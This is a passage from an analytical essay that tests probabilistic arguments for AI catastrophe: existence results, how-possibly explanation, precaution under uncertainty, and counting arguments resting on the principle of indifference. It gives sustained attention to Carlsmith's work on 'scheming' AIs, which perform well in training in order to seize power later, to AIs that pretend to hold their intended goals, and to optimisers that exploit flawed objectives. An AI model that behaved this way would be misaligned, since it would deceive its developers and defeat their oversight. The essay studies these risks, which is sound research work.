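| 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 1.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 |

All three people end at 0.10 because they all set h at 0.10. If they had set it at 0.001, they would all have ended at 0.001. The existence result shows that such an agent is possible, but the value of h has to come from information about data, training, testing and the people in charge.

The table also assumes that the possible agent refutes what the person believed. N might mean that *no possible* agent combines high intelligence with harmful goals, or only that no agent *humans could build* does so. A formula for an agent larger than its environment refutes the first version of N but not the second. Suppose the person gives 0.1 of the 0.3 to the first version and 0.2 to only the second being true. Ruling out the first leaves 0.9 of their original probability, of which 0.7 belongs to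 the case where both versions are false. The chance of harm is now (0.7 ÷ 0.9) × 0.1, or about 0.078, so it has risen by less than one percentage point instead of three.

The orthogonality thesis can even lower someone's estimate of the chance of harm, depending on what they believed before. A person might give N a probability of 0.3 and give 0.1 to the opposite view, that high intelligence *always* brings harmful goals. With h at 0.1 for the remaining 0.6, their estimate is 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.16. The thesis refutes both N and the opposite view, so it should lower their estimate to 0.10.

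These calculations hold h fixed, which is reasonable if the exception to N is a formula or a thought experiment. An engineer who refutes N by training a harmful system also learns something about training, and may have to revise h.

### Explaining how something could happen

Philosophers of science have studied a kind of explanation that similarly removes a barrier. In the 1950s, many of them held that explaining an event means showing that it followed from general laws and earlier conditions, and so could have been expected. The philosopher William Dray argued in *Explaining Why and Explaining How*, a chapter of his 1957 book on historical explanation, that some good explanations do less than this.

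Dray's main example is a baseball game in Victoria, British Columbia. The radio announcer said that a long fly ball was going to hit high up on the fence, and then that the centre fielder had caught it. Listeners who knew that the fence was twenty feet high couldn't understand how. The fielder had run up the ladder of a scorekeeper's platform at the back of the field. Once the listeners know this, they no longer have a reason to think that he couldn't have caught the ball, but it doesn't show that he was bound to catch it, or even likely to. Dray called this explaining "how-possibly", as opposed to "why-necessarily". He held that a how-possibly explanation completely answers its own question, though it always makes sense to go on and ask why the thing happened.

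Many people presume that anything clever enough to take over the world would see that paperclips are pointless. The orthogonality thesis's supporters argue that planning consists of factual questions, which removes this presumption in the same way that the ladder removed the objection to the catch. But Dray's listeners already had good reason to believe the catch had happened, because a reliable announcer had told them about it. Nobody can report what future AI projects will produce, so we lack that kind of reason to believe they will produce an AI that pursues paperclips.

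Dray's other examples are similar. In one, a holidaymaker hears that an avalanche has destroyed his usual resort and protests that those hills never have enough snow. Somebody explains that the winter was exceptionally severe. The severe winter makes the news credible, but it would not by itself have been a reason to announce that the resort was gone.

Philosophers of biology have asked how how-possibly explanations relate to accounts of what actually happened. Robert Brandon, writing about biological adaptation in 1990, treated how-possibly explanations as incomplete. On his view, a biologist starts with a story in which some of the conditions are guesses. As evidence for those conditions comes in, the story gradually becomes an explanation of how the trait actually evolved. Patrick Forber distinguished stories that are compatible with evolutionary theory in general from stories that are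 also compatible with what biologists know about the particular species and its history. He thought that how-possibly explanations help to settle which hypotheses are serious rivals, and that biologists then need further evidence to choose among them.

Brandon's view fits AI forecasts quite well. In one how-possibly story, developers reward a system for answers that users like, the system comes to want approval above all else, tests fail to reveal this, and the company releases the system. Turning this story into a forecast would require evidence of how often this kind of reward has that effect, how often tests would miss it, and how often a company would then release the system. If each of these three outcomes had a 50% probability given the steps before it, the whole story would have a probability of 12.5%. Adding uncertain details makes a story easier to picture but less likely to be true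 as a whole.

Showing that something is possible is also different from explaining how it is possible. *How to Explain How-Possibly* argues that any good account of how-possibly explanations must preserve this distinction. A formula for an agent that pursues whatever goal one inserts shows that a paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but it doesn't explain how a company might end up with one. The story about approval does describe a way this could happen. *Three conceptions of explaining how possibly* observes that one potential account of how something comes about is usually followed by a range of others. Critics of AI risk who refute one scenario sometimes forget that other routes may lead to the same outcome. There are likewise many routes to a harmless AI.

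### Choosing without probabilities

Even if an existence result can't supply a probability and nobody has a reliable one from elsewhere, possibilities should have some influence on what people do, according to Betz (2010) in *What's the worst case?*. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished certainty, risk, where we know the probabilities of the outcomes, and uncertainty, where we know at most which outcomes are possible. Betz argues that for some systems, such as the global climate, we have no reliable probabilities and have to predict what is possible instead.

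Betz uses "possible" to mean consistent with what we currently know, which is different from belonging to the design space. A paperclip maximiser might belong to the design space even if we knew enough about every AI project to rule out that any of them would build one.

In *Varieties of Possibility*, Betz (2009) proposes using several labels instead of the single word "possible". If we count an outcome as possible only after somebody has shown that it fits what we know, we may overlook real dangers, but if we count every outcome that nobody has ruled out, we include many fanciful ones. His 2016 chapter, *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, distinguishes "verified" possibilities, which somebody has shown to be consistent with our knowledge, from "falsified" ones, which conflict with it. A third group contains the outcomes for which nobody has shown either.

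Outcomes that have been neither verified as possible nor ruled out can matter a great deal. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, based its range of possible sea-level rises entirely on computer simulations. Scientists already knew that these simulations left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. Rises above the range were therefore unverified, but nobody had ruled them out, and Betz criticises the panel for omitting them. The IPCC later began to report robust upper bounds as well.

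Decision theorists have several rules for choosing between options when they know the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. The most cautious, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A milder rule takes an average of each option's best and worst outcomes, weighted by how hopeful the decision-maker is willing to be. Suppose, with invented values, that a company can release an AI system now, which is worth 100 at best and −1,000 at worst, or test it for another year, which is worth 60 at best and −50 at worst. Under maximin, the company should test. Under the weighted rule, it should also test unless it gives the best outcomes more than about 96% of the weight.

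### Does this license fear of anything?

This reasoning can go wrong because one can imagine a catastrophe following from almost any action. Even another year of tests might give a more careless rival time to release something worse. If that outcome is also worth −1,000, maximin no longer favours either option. Betz accepts in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* that arguments that an option might lead to disaster are weak and preliminary when the alternative might lead to an equally bad one. Without some way to dismiss far-fetched outcomes, a nervous person could use such rules to oppose anything, and a clever opponent could always reply that the alternative might be just as disastrous.

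Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, responds to this objection. His version of the precautionary principle recommends protective measures if an outcome would be seriously harmful and there are good enough grounds to take it seriously. Defenders often add that the worse the harm, the less evidence one should demand. Taken alone, this addition would justify the paranoia that critics complain of, since one could make up for a lack of evidence by imagining a worse catastrophe. Hopster therefore requires a minimum of evidence before the size of the harm counts at all. His example is the fear that 5G networks will cause enormous damage to people's health. There seems to be no credible scientific basis for this fear, so the principle doesn't apply.

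By this standard, the existence of a harmful agent in the design space is not a reason for precautions. A world in which 5G masts make everyone ill is also logically possible. Someone who argues for precautions against harmful AI also has to give reasons based on real projects.

Hopster's threshold is a problem for anyone who hoped to avoid probabilities entirely. He argues that if we can tell a real possibility from a fantasy, we must have some evidence for it, and we could express that evidence as a probability, however vague. In his made-up example, scientists might put the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet has already become unstable at somewhere between 1% and 18%. That range is too wide for an ordinary cost-benefit calculation, but it excludes zero.

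Betz and Hopster seem to disagree about outcomes that nobody has either verified or ruled out. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared that it would create microscopic black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group replied that no consistent physical theory allowed such black holes to be stable and also take in matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he objects that there might be a consistent theory that nobody has thought of. That is true, but one could raise the same objection to almost any machine. In the sea-level case, by contrast, scientists could name the process that their models left out.

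An outcome nobody has excluded probably deserves attention when there is a specific reason to think current knowledge is missing something relevant to it. Harmful AI meets this condition better than the black holes did. Because a system's goals result from training, developers can't be sure which goals it will end up with. This uncertainty comes from the development process, not from the range of possible designs. It justifies taking the danger seriously but doesn't show how large the danger is.

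### Who has to prove what

Some defenders of the early arguments about AI risk think critics put the burden of proof on the wrong side. In an online discussion of how to restate those arguments for modern machine learning, one participant recalled that otherwise thoughtful people used to believe a smarter AI would be good because it would work out what is right. They also believed that it wouldn't deceive us or take our resources unless it hated us or somebody had programmed it to. The early arguments refuted both beliefs and, in this participant's opinion, also made disaster the default expectation for anyone who didn't yet know how people would build AI.

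The participant compared the situation to a game with a many-sided die that the players know is loaded. At first they think that only one symbol brings disaster, but then they learn that every symbol except one does. They should become much more worried, even though they don't know in whose favour the die is loaded.

An opponent in the same discussion objected that nobody had shown that the vast majority of possible goals lead to disaster. Many goals are limited, the opponent argued, such as putting a strawberry on a plate and then stopping. People also build only a small part of what is possible, and they mostly build things that do what they want. The defender answered that this last point depends on the choice of reference class, the group of comparable cases used to estimate a rate. One could equally compare advanced AI with an invasive species that displaces its predecessors, or with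 earlier technologies that had unexpected side effects. The defender considered the space of possible goals one more reasonable reference class.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher who has examined the early arguments closely, illustrates the problem with relying on that class by using cars as a comparison. Almost all possible ways to put together a car leave out the steering wheel, but we learn very little from this about the cars that people make. Garfinkel doesn't think the orthogonality thesis is false, but he thinks it is nowhere near sufficient to justify a high estimate of risk. Many presentations treated it and a few similar premises as nearly sufficient. He argues that they also needed to assume, among other things, that making a system capable and giving it goals are separate processes, so that developers could succeed at the first and fail at the second. A correspondent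 replied that the classic premises are still essential to any argument for AI risk, and that people had merely mistaken a first sketch for the finished argument. But the correspondent thereby concedes Garfinkel's main point, which is that those premises don't establish the conclusion on their own.

The defender's position is reasonable for somebody who knows almost nothing about how AI is made. They have several poor reference classes and no good way to choose among them, so it would be odd to leave one out. As they learn about the actual process, the share of possible goals that are harmful should matter less, just as someone who has seen how cars are built has no reason to worry about the share of possible cars that lack steering wheels. The defender welcomed this kind of progress and gave a 50% chance that people had changed their views too much in response to the early arguments.

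The defender and the critics disagree less than the talk of burdens suggests. In the calculation with N, the same refutation multiplies one person's estimate by ten and another's by 1.01. The defender was thinking of an audience that had been almost certain of N and so was right to change its estimate a lot. The critics were objecting to people who then treated the result as if it had also supplied h.

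A burden of proof can be appropriate in a decision even when it doesn't help in forming an estimate. Hopster mentions solar radiation management, a set of proposals for cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight away from it. He writes that once there are grounds for taking a catastrophic side effect seriously, regulators might ask the technology's supporters for positive evidence that it is safe, instead of having to prove it dangerous themselves. A government could demand the same of AI companies because the harm from a disaster would be so great, while still believing that the chance of one is only 5%.

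## Counting possible goals and the principle of indifference

An existence result needs only one possible agent. Counting arguments are more ambitious, because they start from how common a property is among the possible agents and end with a probability. A typical one runs as follows:

1. A superintelligent AI will have a final goal from an enormous range of possible goals.
2. Only a tiny share of the goals in that range are compatible with human survival.
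3. We know of no good reason why the development process would favour that tiny share.
4. Therefore, a superintelligent AI will very probably have a goal that is incompatible with human survival.

Premise 1 is close to the orthogonality thesis, and critics of counting arguments mostly don't dispute it. Premise 2 is harder to interpret than it looks, because there are infinitely many possible goals (wanting exactly one paperclip, exactly two, and so on). If the list were finite, one could count the harmless goals and divide by the total. With infinitely many goals, the harmless share is undefined until somebody chooses a measure, which is a rule that assigns weights to the goals.

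The whole numbers show why, since the share of them that is even depends on the order in which one lists them. In the usual order, every second number is even, so the share is half. But one can also list them as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6 and so on, with two odd numbers before each even one. This list also includes every whole number exactly once, but the share of even numbers along it approaches a third.

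The step from premise 3 to the conclusion also depends on a measure. The share in premise 2 equals a project's chance of producing a friendly AI only if the development process gives each goal a probability that matches its weight, as in the earlier example of a project that picks its goal by lottery. Premise 3 doesn't establish this, since it is only the claim that we are ignorant. Moving from ignorance to equal probabilities requires the principle of indifference.

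### Bertrand's chords

*The Principles of Probability* (Swanson 2024) traces the principle to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 defined the probability of an event as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of all cases, provided that we are equally undecided about each case. In 1921 the economist John Maynard Keynes stated the rule that if we know no reason to favour one of several alternatives, they are equally probable relative to what we know. He also warned that this rule could lead to contradictions. The rule can still be reasonable. Physicists who explain heat by the motion of molecules assume that all the microscopic states of an isolated system are equally likely, and their theory works very well.

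The best-known contradiction comes from Joseph Bertrand, who in 1888 imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its three corners on the circumference. Somebody draws a chord, a straight line from one point on the circumference to another, at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? Each side lies half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if it passes closer to the centre than that. Bertrand gave three answers:

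- *Random endpoints: 1/3.* Choose two points on the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits on the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls between the other two corners, and that arc is a third of the circumference.
- *Random distance from the centre: 1/2.* Choose a radius, choose a point on it, and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies on the inner half of the radius.
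- *Random midpoint: 1/4.* Choose any point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its middle. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, which has a quarter of the area.

Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely, and nothing in the question favours one set over another. If we knew how the person had drawn the chord, there would be one right answer. For example, someone who threw a dart at random into the circle and used the point where it landed as the chord's midpoint would get a long chord a quarter of the time.

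Swanson thinks this is a paradox only for people who expect the principle to give a unique answer. In his rigorous version, the principle requires only that the probabilities stay the same when one rotates the circle. Rotating a chord doesn't change its length, so Swanson is able to prove that any proportion of long chords from 0 to 1 is consistent with the principle.

He also shows that a seemingly harmless change in how a problem is described can change what the principle implies. Suppose we have an unknown number between 0 and 1. By itself, the principle implies nothing about it. But if we add a second number, equal to 1 minus the first, and can't tell which of the two was the original, the principle implies that the unknown number is as likely to be above 1/2 as below it. With a different rule for making the second number, the dividing point is 1/3 instead.

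Even a rigorous principle of indifference yields equal probabilities only where some symmetry makes the possibilities interchangeable, as rotation does for chords of a circle. This is awkward for counting arguments about AI, because nobody has found a symmetry that exchanges friendly goals for paperclip goals. A critic of counting arguments, writing online in 2026, compared choosing what to count to choosing a map projection. Greenland looks almost as big as Africa on a Mercator map, so someone who judged areas from that map would be badly wrong even if they measured it correctly.

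### Ten features or one

The same thing happens if we count goals. Suppose a friendly AI has to get ten things right, such as caring about people's lives, caring about their freedom, telling the truth and accepting correction. Each comes out either right or wrong, independently of the others, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. Only one is friendly, so if we treat the combinations as equally likely, the chance of a friendly AI is 1 in 1,024.

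Now suppose that all ten features depend on one thing the AI learns in training. Either it learns to want what its developers meant, and the ten features follow, or it learns some cruder substitute and gets them wrong. If we treat these two cases as equally likely, the chance of a friendly AI is 1 in 2. Both calculations describe the same friendly AI, but they differ in whether the features come separately or together. That is a fact about how the AI learns, and we can't discover it by applying the principle of indifference.

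The 50% that both calculations assign to each feature is also a guess. Changing it makes a large difference:

| Chance that each independent feature comes out right | Friendly AI, ten features | Friendly AI, one feature |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 0.1% | 50% |
| 90% | about 35% | 90% |
| 99% | about 90% | 99% |

A pessimist might reasonably reply that a single feature could come out right only 10% of the time, which would be much worse than needing ten features that each come out right 99% of the time. Having many requirements is a reason for worry if each is hard to meet and they don't tend to be met together, but anyone who argues from the number of requirements has to show both.

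### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

The most careful counting argument about AI appears in *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith 2023), which asks whether an AI might perform well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. Carlsmith, who wrote the report at the foundation Open Philanthropy, put the probability of such scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train an AI that has coherent goals, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than humans.

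Carlsmith's example is a model that gets reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is roughly the stretch of time over which training pushes the model to do well. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score highly. Its goal could be the coins themselves, something so closely tied to coins that pursuing it collects them anyway, or the reward. A schemer's goal could be almost anything that reaches beyond the episode. If it wanted to maximize paperclips, staples or happiness over all of time, it would have a reason to collect coins now so that it could pursue that goal later. This assumes that doing well in training is a good way for the model to gain power, which Carlsmith doubts in places. If it is, there are "more" high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds, so other things equal we should expect training to produce a schemer.

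This improves on the argument from all possible goals. Garfinkel's comparison with cars that lack steering wheels shows that the earlier argument ignores how engineers select among designs. Carlsmith allows for that selection by setting aside every model that performs badly, and argues that schemers outnumber the others among the models that are left. He also acknowledges that he uses "count" loosely to mean a measure, although a network on a real computer has a finite number of possible settings, so one could count those literally.

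Carlsmith calls the step from "there are more schemers" to "training probably selects a schemer" the strict counting argument, and he doesn't rely on it. It would work if training were equally likely to select each high-scoring model. But schemers differ as a class from other models, and training might favour one class over another. He compares this with guessing where someone called Bob went for dinner in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. The chance that Bob ate Chinese food is 1,000 in 1,101, or about 91%, if we treat every restaurant as equally likely, and one in three if we treat every cuisine as equally likely. If we know that Bob loves Mexican food and can't stand Chinese, we can use that knowledge instead of either figure.

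Carlsmith also uses an example to show that selection can quickly overcome even an astronomical ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals. In his example, the ratio is 2^100 to one, or about 10^30 to one. Training improves a network through a long series of small adjustments. If each adjustment can at least halve the set of remaining goals, 100 adjustments are enough to cancel the imbalance. A large training run may involve over a million adjustments, according to an informal estimate he got from a friend. He made up the ratio, and he isn't claiming that training would use its adjustments in this way.

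The argument that moves Carlsmith is the "hazy" counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up as a schemer and still get high reward, so unless there is a strong further reason to think training would not select a schemer, the possibility deserves "substantive weight". He admits that this argument is unprincipled and informal, but it still depends partly on the number of ways. A model could also do well in training because it wants the laboratory's staff to get a raise, and Carlsmith wouldn't give that possibility substantive weight, because it involves one peculiar goal while scheming involves a great many.

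The hazy argument gives a reason not to dismiss scheming, but it doesn't establish whether a "substantive" probability means 3% or 40%. Two people who accept it could still disagree about nearly everything that matters in practice.

### Why networks don't just memorise

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attack both of Carlsmith's arguments with a parody. A network overfits if it gets its training examples right but fails on new ones. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, while one that overfits can do almost anything on them. So there are "more" networks that overfit, and other things equal we should expect training to produce one. Before the rise of deep learning, many people wrongly expected this of any network with more adjustable numbers than training examples.

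Actual networks learn to add, but if we applied the principle of indifference to all the possible ways of answering addition problems, we would expect them to fail. Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so there are about 10^430,100,828 ways to assign an answer to every problem. The network trained on only 992 problems, and about 10^430,096,561 of the assignments get all 992 right. An assignment drawn at random from these would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of being right about any other problem, so it would solve around 5,000 of the remaining 100 million or so. Belrose and Pope tried to calculate the share of these assignments that get more than half of the remaining problems right, but it was too small for the software they used.

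Tom Goldstein and colleagues found that neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new examples. They trained networks with an extra reward for doing badly on examples outside the training set, and got networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. In one experiment, ordinary training reached a network that scored 98.5% on new examples, even though it was surrounded by networks that fit the training data just as well and scored below 53%, where guessing would score 50%. Showing that bad networks exist, even close by, therefore doesn't show that training will produce one.

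Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference. They say dice and coins seem to support it only because people make them to behave that way. If the principle is applied to the angles at which a die might come to rest, it implies that dice should often end up balanced on a corner. If the possibilities are "it happens" and "it doesn't", it gives everything a probability of 50%. They think the hazy argument fails as well, because one could have argued just as vaguely that there are lots of ways to overfit.

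Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. This doesn't follow from the parody. If the principle of indifference is invalid, we lose one argument that scheming is likely, but that isn't evidence that scheming is unlikely. A figure as low as 0.1% would have to rest on their separate reasons for thinking that training disfavours schemers. One reader agreed that the strict argument was very weak and the hazy one weak, but still thought it much too early for such confidence. The reader pointed out that developers might accidentally reward scheming, a worry that doesn't depend on counting.

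### Are goals the right thing to count?

Some philosophers try to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer suggests applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If X explains Y, one may spread probability evenly over the values of X and must then work out the probabilities for Y from those. On this view, one could reject the parody's count of functions and keep the count of goals, as long as an AI's goal explains its behaviour.

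That would be plausible if an AI had a "goal slot", a separate part that holds its goal, and an engine that pursues whatever is in the slot. Belrose and Pope doubt that training produces anything like this, because a system that could pursue any goal would have to keep a lot of knowledge that is useless for its task. They think talk of goals is a way of summarising behaviour. For example, a frog that snaps at flies also snaps at small black dots, and they think there may be no fact about which of the two it is trying to catch.

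Even an explicit goal inside a system might not be what the system as a whole pursues. They imagine hospital software that asks a language model for possible plans for an operation, estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the one with the lowest estimate. If the software searched through more and more plans, it would find ones that exploit flaws in the estimate, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. It wouldn't become a schemer that blackmails the administrators to prevent lawsuits.

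Carlsmith replied that explicit goals do explain some behaviour. A person who buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there has represented the goal and worked out how to reach it. If future AIs plan as people do, their goals will be just as real. He agreed that scheming is a much stranger hypothesis if AIs have goals only in a looser sense.

He seems right that an AI capable of elaborate scheming would need goals in about the sense that people have them. But this doesn't justify the counting argument. A person's wish to go to New York explains why they bought a ticket, and something else explains the wish. Data and training likewise explain an AI's goals, so by Huemer's own rule the goals are not fundamental enough for the principle of indifference to apply to them.

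### How much the overfitting case proves

Carlsmith's main reply was that before anyone had evidence about neural networks, it would have been reasonable to give overfitting a substantial probability. Reasoning isn't bad just because it gives weight to something false. Someone who knew all the paradoxes of the principle of indifference but nothing about machine learning shouldn't have been astonished if networks had turned out to overfit.

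Carlsmith returned to the example of Bob, supposing that the town also has 1,000 cinemas, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that we learn Bob played golf last week. We would have guessed the cinema, but Carlsmith doesn't think this mistake tells us much about where Bob had dinner. He also asked what the critics would use instead of the principle. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer and we know nothing else, almost everybody would put the chance that any particular resident is the murderer at roughly one in a thousand, even though nobody built the town to be fair, as people do with dice.

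The golf example makes the evidence look weaker than it is. In task after task, networks have learned patterns that carry over to new data. If Bob had passed over the most numerous kind of venue on a hundred different outings, we would stop counting venues to predict his choices, though we still wouldn't know what he prefers for dinner. Carlsmith's better point is that critics need to name a property that training favours and that honest models have but schemers lack. Generalising well isn't obviously such a property, because a schemer may also generalise well. It pursues the same goal during and after training, and only its behaviour changes when it gets the chance to act.

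Another reader objected that people avoid overfitting today because earlier researchers ran into it and found ways to prevent it. On this view, someone without those methods should expect to overfit, and we are in that position with scheming. The reader admitted to not knowing the history well, and in making the objection conceded that the outcome depends on the method, not on how many bad networks there are. But scheming is harder to detect than overfitting. Developers can check for overfitting easily, and as often as they like, by testing the network on examples they have held back. A schemer would do well on such tests on purpose. So even if both problems were equally common at the start, people would find it far harder to learn how to avoid scheming.

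### "Almost any measure"

The most interesting defence of counting does not depend on finding the one correct measure. Its defenders argue that nearly all reasonable ways of spreading weight over possible goals give friendly goals very little, and that a measure on which friendly goals are common has to include a lot of specific information about what humans care about. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay took this position, and so did a participant in the 2026 discussion in which the critic made the comparison with map projections.

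The participant imagined a vast network and all the possible settings of its internal numbers. A tiny fraction of those settings would produce a superintelligence, and only a tiny fraction of those superintelligences would be friendly. This seems to me likely to be true of unselected settings.

The critic replied that this is a counting argument about counting arguments, and compared it to a case in biology. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, the critic suggested, hardly any would produce one with legs, since most would produce blobs of brain or other thinking tissue. By the defender's reasoning, we should be very surprised that any animal smarter than a mouse has legs. But evolution produced legs without much trouble, because they are useful to animals that have to move around. The critic concluded that we don't know how hard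 it is to create a selection process that reliably leads to AIs that don't kill us.

The comparison counts against the inference from "rare under almost any measure" to "hard to get", but it gives no reason to expect friendly AIs. Legs became common because animals with legs left more offspring. Training rewards friendly behaviour, but an AI could behave that way because it is friendly or because it is pretending. We would still need to know whether training favours AIs that are friendly over AIs that pretend to be.

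The defender had already conceded most of this, illustrating the view with the first numbers that came to mind. The defender put the chance that a random superintelligent network is friendly at something like one in 10^9999, then raised it to around 20% for a network that starts out already trained on data, and to perhaps 50% after further training. Still, in this example the two stages of training undo almost all of the improbability that counting suggests. The critic accepted that counting gives some evidence, but less the further the count is from how developers actually train systems.

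### Faces and proteins

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives an example of training hitting a tiny target nearly every time. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile because a powerful AI that lacked just one of them, such as our dislike of boredom, might fill the future with one perfect moment repeated forever. Grace replies that one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks normal. Yet systems that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She shows eight generated faces, which she says she didn't cherry-pick, and mentions once seeing one made of neon green goo.

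The target here really is tiny. Even a picture made of 100 by 100 black or white dots has 2^10,000 possible versions (about 10^3,010), and almost all of them look like static. Someone who reasoned from the share of possible pictures that show a face would never expect a machine to draw one. A child who draws a face from memory might forget the nose, and a person who lists human values from memory might forget boredom. A machine that learns from many examples makes different and usually smaller mistakes.

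Grace adds the important caveat that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and only pretends to have the goal its developers wanted. Its real goal could then be almost anything, rather than something close to the intended one. Face generators don't raise this problem, because anyone can look at the picture and see whether the face has a nose.

Belrose and Pope's hospital example raises a further difficulty. A face generator produces typical faces, but an AI that pursues a goal searches for outcomes that score extremely well. Its learned idea of a safe operation may be accurate for ordinary plans but wrong for the strange plan that scores highest out of a billion. So face generators show that learning can find a tiny region of the possibilities, but they leave open whether a learned goal stays good when a powerful system pushes it to extremes.

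In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares arguments for AI doom with creationist arguments against evolution. Creationists count the possible proteins, note that hardly any of them work, and calculate odds such as one in 10^77 of finding a working one by chance. Mutations are random, but natural selection keeps the useful ones, so evolution doesn't have to find a whole protein at once. Working proteins also resemble other working proteins. For example, the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% alike, which makes it fairly easy to get from one to the other. Gyges objects that calculating the odds of assembling a protein from nothing leaves out these smaller steps.

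Developers likewise work in steps, starting from existing systems and from data that people produced. Gyges is right that the size of the whole space reveals very little about where such a search will end. But creationists use their count to deny something that has already happened, whereas nobody has yet built a friendly superintelligence. Evolution finds working proteins because it selects for proteins that work. The two sides disagree about whether training selects for friendly goals or only for behaviour that looks friendly to the people giving out the reward. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still cause a disaster, but objects to the claim that they are bound to.

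### Many ways to perform well in training

The claim that they are bound to, at least with anything like current techniques, is the subject of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay quotes the book's website on why an AI would aim at anything other than what its training aimed at: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." Gyges quotes a stronger claim from the book itself, that a mature AI's preferences are practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely" to match ours, however people train it.

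The sentence could be a count of possible goals or a claim about training. Gyges reads it as a count, partly because "vanishingly unlikely" is a technical term for cases where one space is vastly larger than another. That is weak evidence, since many people use the phrase without any mathematics in mind. A better reason is that the sentence combines an inability to predict the result with confidence about what it won't be, and these fit together only in something like a lottery. We can't predict which ticket will win, and for that very reason we are confident that ours won't. This reasoning is sound if all the tickets have about the same chance. If some are far more likely to win, not knowing which ones doesn't justify confidence that ours will lose.

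So as it stands the argument is a count, although a narrower one than the count of all possible minds, because it covers only the goals that would lead to good performance in training. If many goals lead to the same good performance, the performance doesn't prove that the AI has the goal its developers intended. But to reach "vanishingly unlikely", Yudkowsky and Soares also need to claim that training gives the intended goal no large advantage over its many rivals.

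The commenter who quoted the website objected that the bare argument would also predict failure in image recognition and speech synthesis, where systems work even though there are many ways to do well on the training examples. Language models even follow instructions in languages that were absent from their instruction-training examples. A defender answered that the argument never assumed equal chances. The defender claimed that, on any reasonable description of which networks training tends to produce, the unwanted outcomes that fit the training data still vastly outweigh the wanted ones. That is a claim about training, and it would support the conclusion if true, but the defender gave no measurement or derivation for it.

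A third participant explained why the successes with images and speech might not carry over. The number of goals that lead to good performance depends on what the AI understands. A simple system that doesn't know it is in training does well only if it pursues something close to what its developers reward. A system that understands its situation and cares about the distant future could do well with nearly any goal, because it would see that giving the right answers now serves that goal later. The same participant said that if this kind of scheming is ruled out for other reasons, counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom.

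This is the best argument that the number of ways matters more as AIs become more capable. But it doesn't show that the ways are equally likely. By the time an AI understands its situation, earlier training has already given it goals, so it doesn't pick one at random. Carlsmith notes that this earlier training penalises a schemer-like goal whenever pursuing it reduces the model's reward.

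## How training weights the possible outcomes

A neural network's parameters are a long list of numbers that determine its output for every input. Each setting of the parameters therefore gives one function, a rule that assigns an output to each input. Training adjusts only the parameters, so it reaches a function more easily if very many settings produce it than if very few do, even though each function appears once in a list of possible functions.

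Different settings of a network can give the same function. For example, if two units in the same layer trade all their connections, every output stays the same. More importantly, a simple function leaves much of the network unused, and the unused part can vary without changing the function. A machine with ten on-off switches, for instance, has 2^10 = 1,024 settings. If the positions of the first three switches are enough to select task A, and the machine then ignores the other seven, 2^7 = 128 settings carry out task A. If selecting task B takes all ten switches, only one setting carries it out. Flipping the switches at random then produces A 128 times as often as B, even though a list of the tasks would include each of them once.

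Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied networks in this way. For a function f, they defined P(f) as the probability that a network computes f when somebody draws its parameters at random. Loosely:

P(f) = parameter settings that compute f ÷ all parameter settings

Parameters can take any value in a range, so the "number" of settings is a volume, and a rule for drawing parameters at random provides the measure that counting arguments need. The choice of rule changed the answer for Bertrand's chords, but when Valle Pérez and colleagues tried several rules on a small network, the probabilities hardly changed. Drawing parameters at random also isn't an arbitrary choice, since training normally starts that way.

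### The simplicity bound

The complexity of a function, K(f), is roughly the length of its shortest description in bits, the zeros and ones of a computer file. No general procedure can calculate this length exactly, so researchers use a stand-in, such as the compressed size of the list of the function's outputs. A list of only zeros compresses to almost nothing, while a list of coin-toss results hardly shrinks.

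With this stand-in, P(f) obeys a bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

The constants a and b depend on the type of network but not on f. If a is 1, every extra bit of complexity halves the largest share a function can have, and 20 extra bits divide it by about a million. The machine with switches is an ideal case, in which task A takes three bits to describe and has a share of 2^−3, and task B takes ten bits and has a share of 2^−10.

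The bound is only an upper limit, so it rules out large shares for complex functions, but a simple function may have a small share too. It also applies only under certain conditions, including that the map from parameters to functions is simple to describe and that many settings lead to the same function. Valle Pérez and colleagues add that the bound doesn't prove that any particular map favours some outputs over others. It describes the pattern if a map does, but experiments were needed to find out whether networks do.

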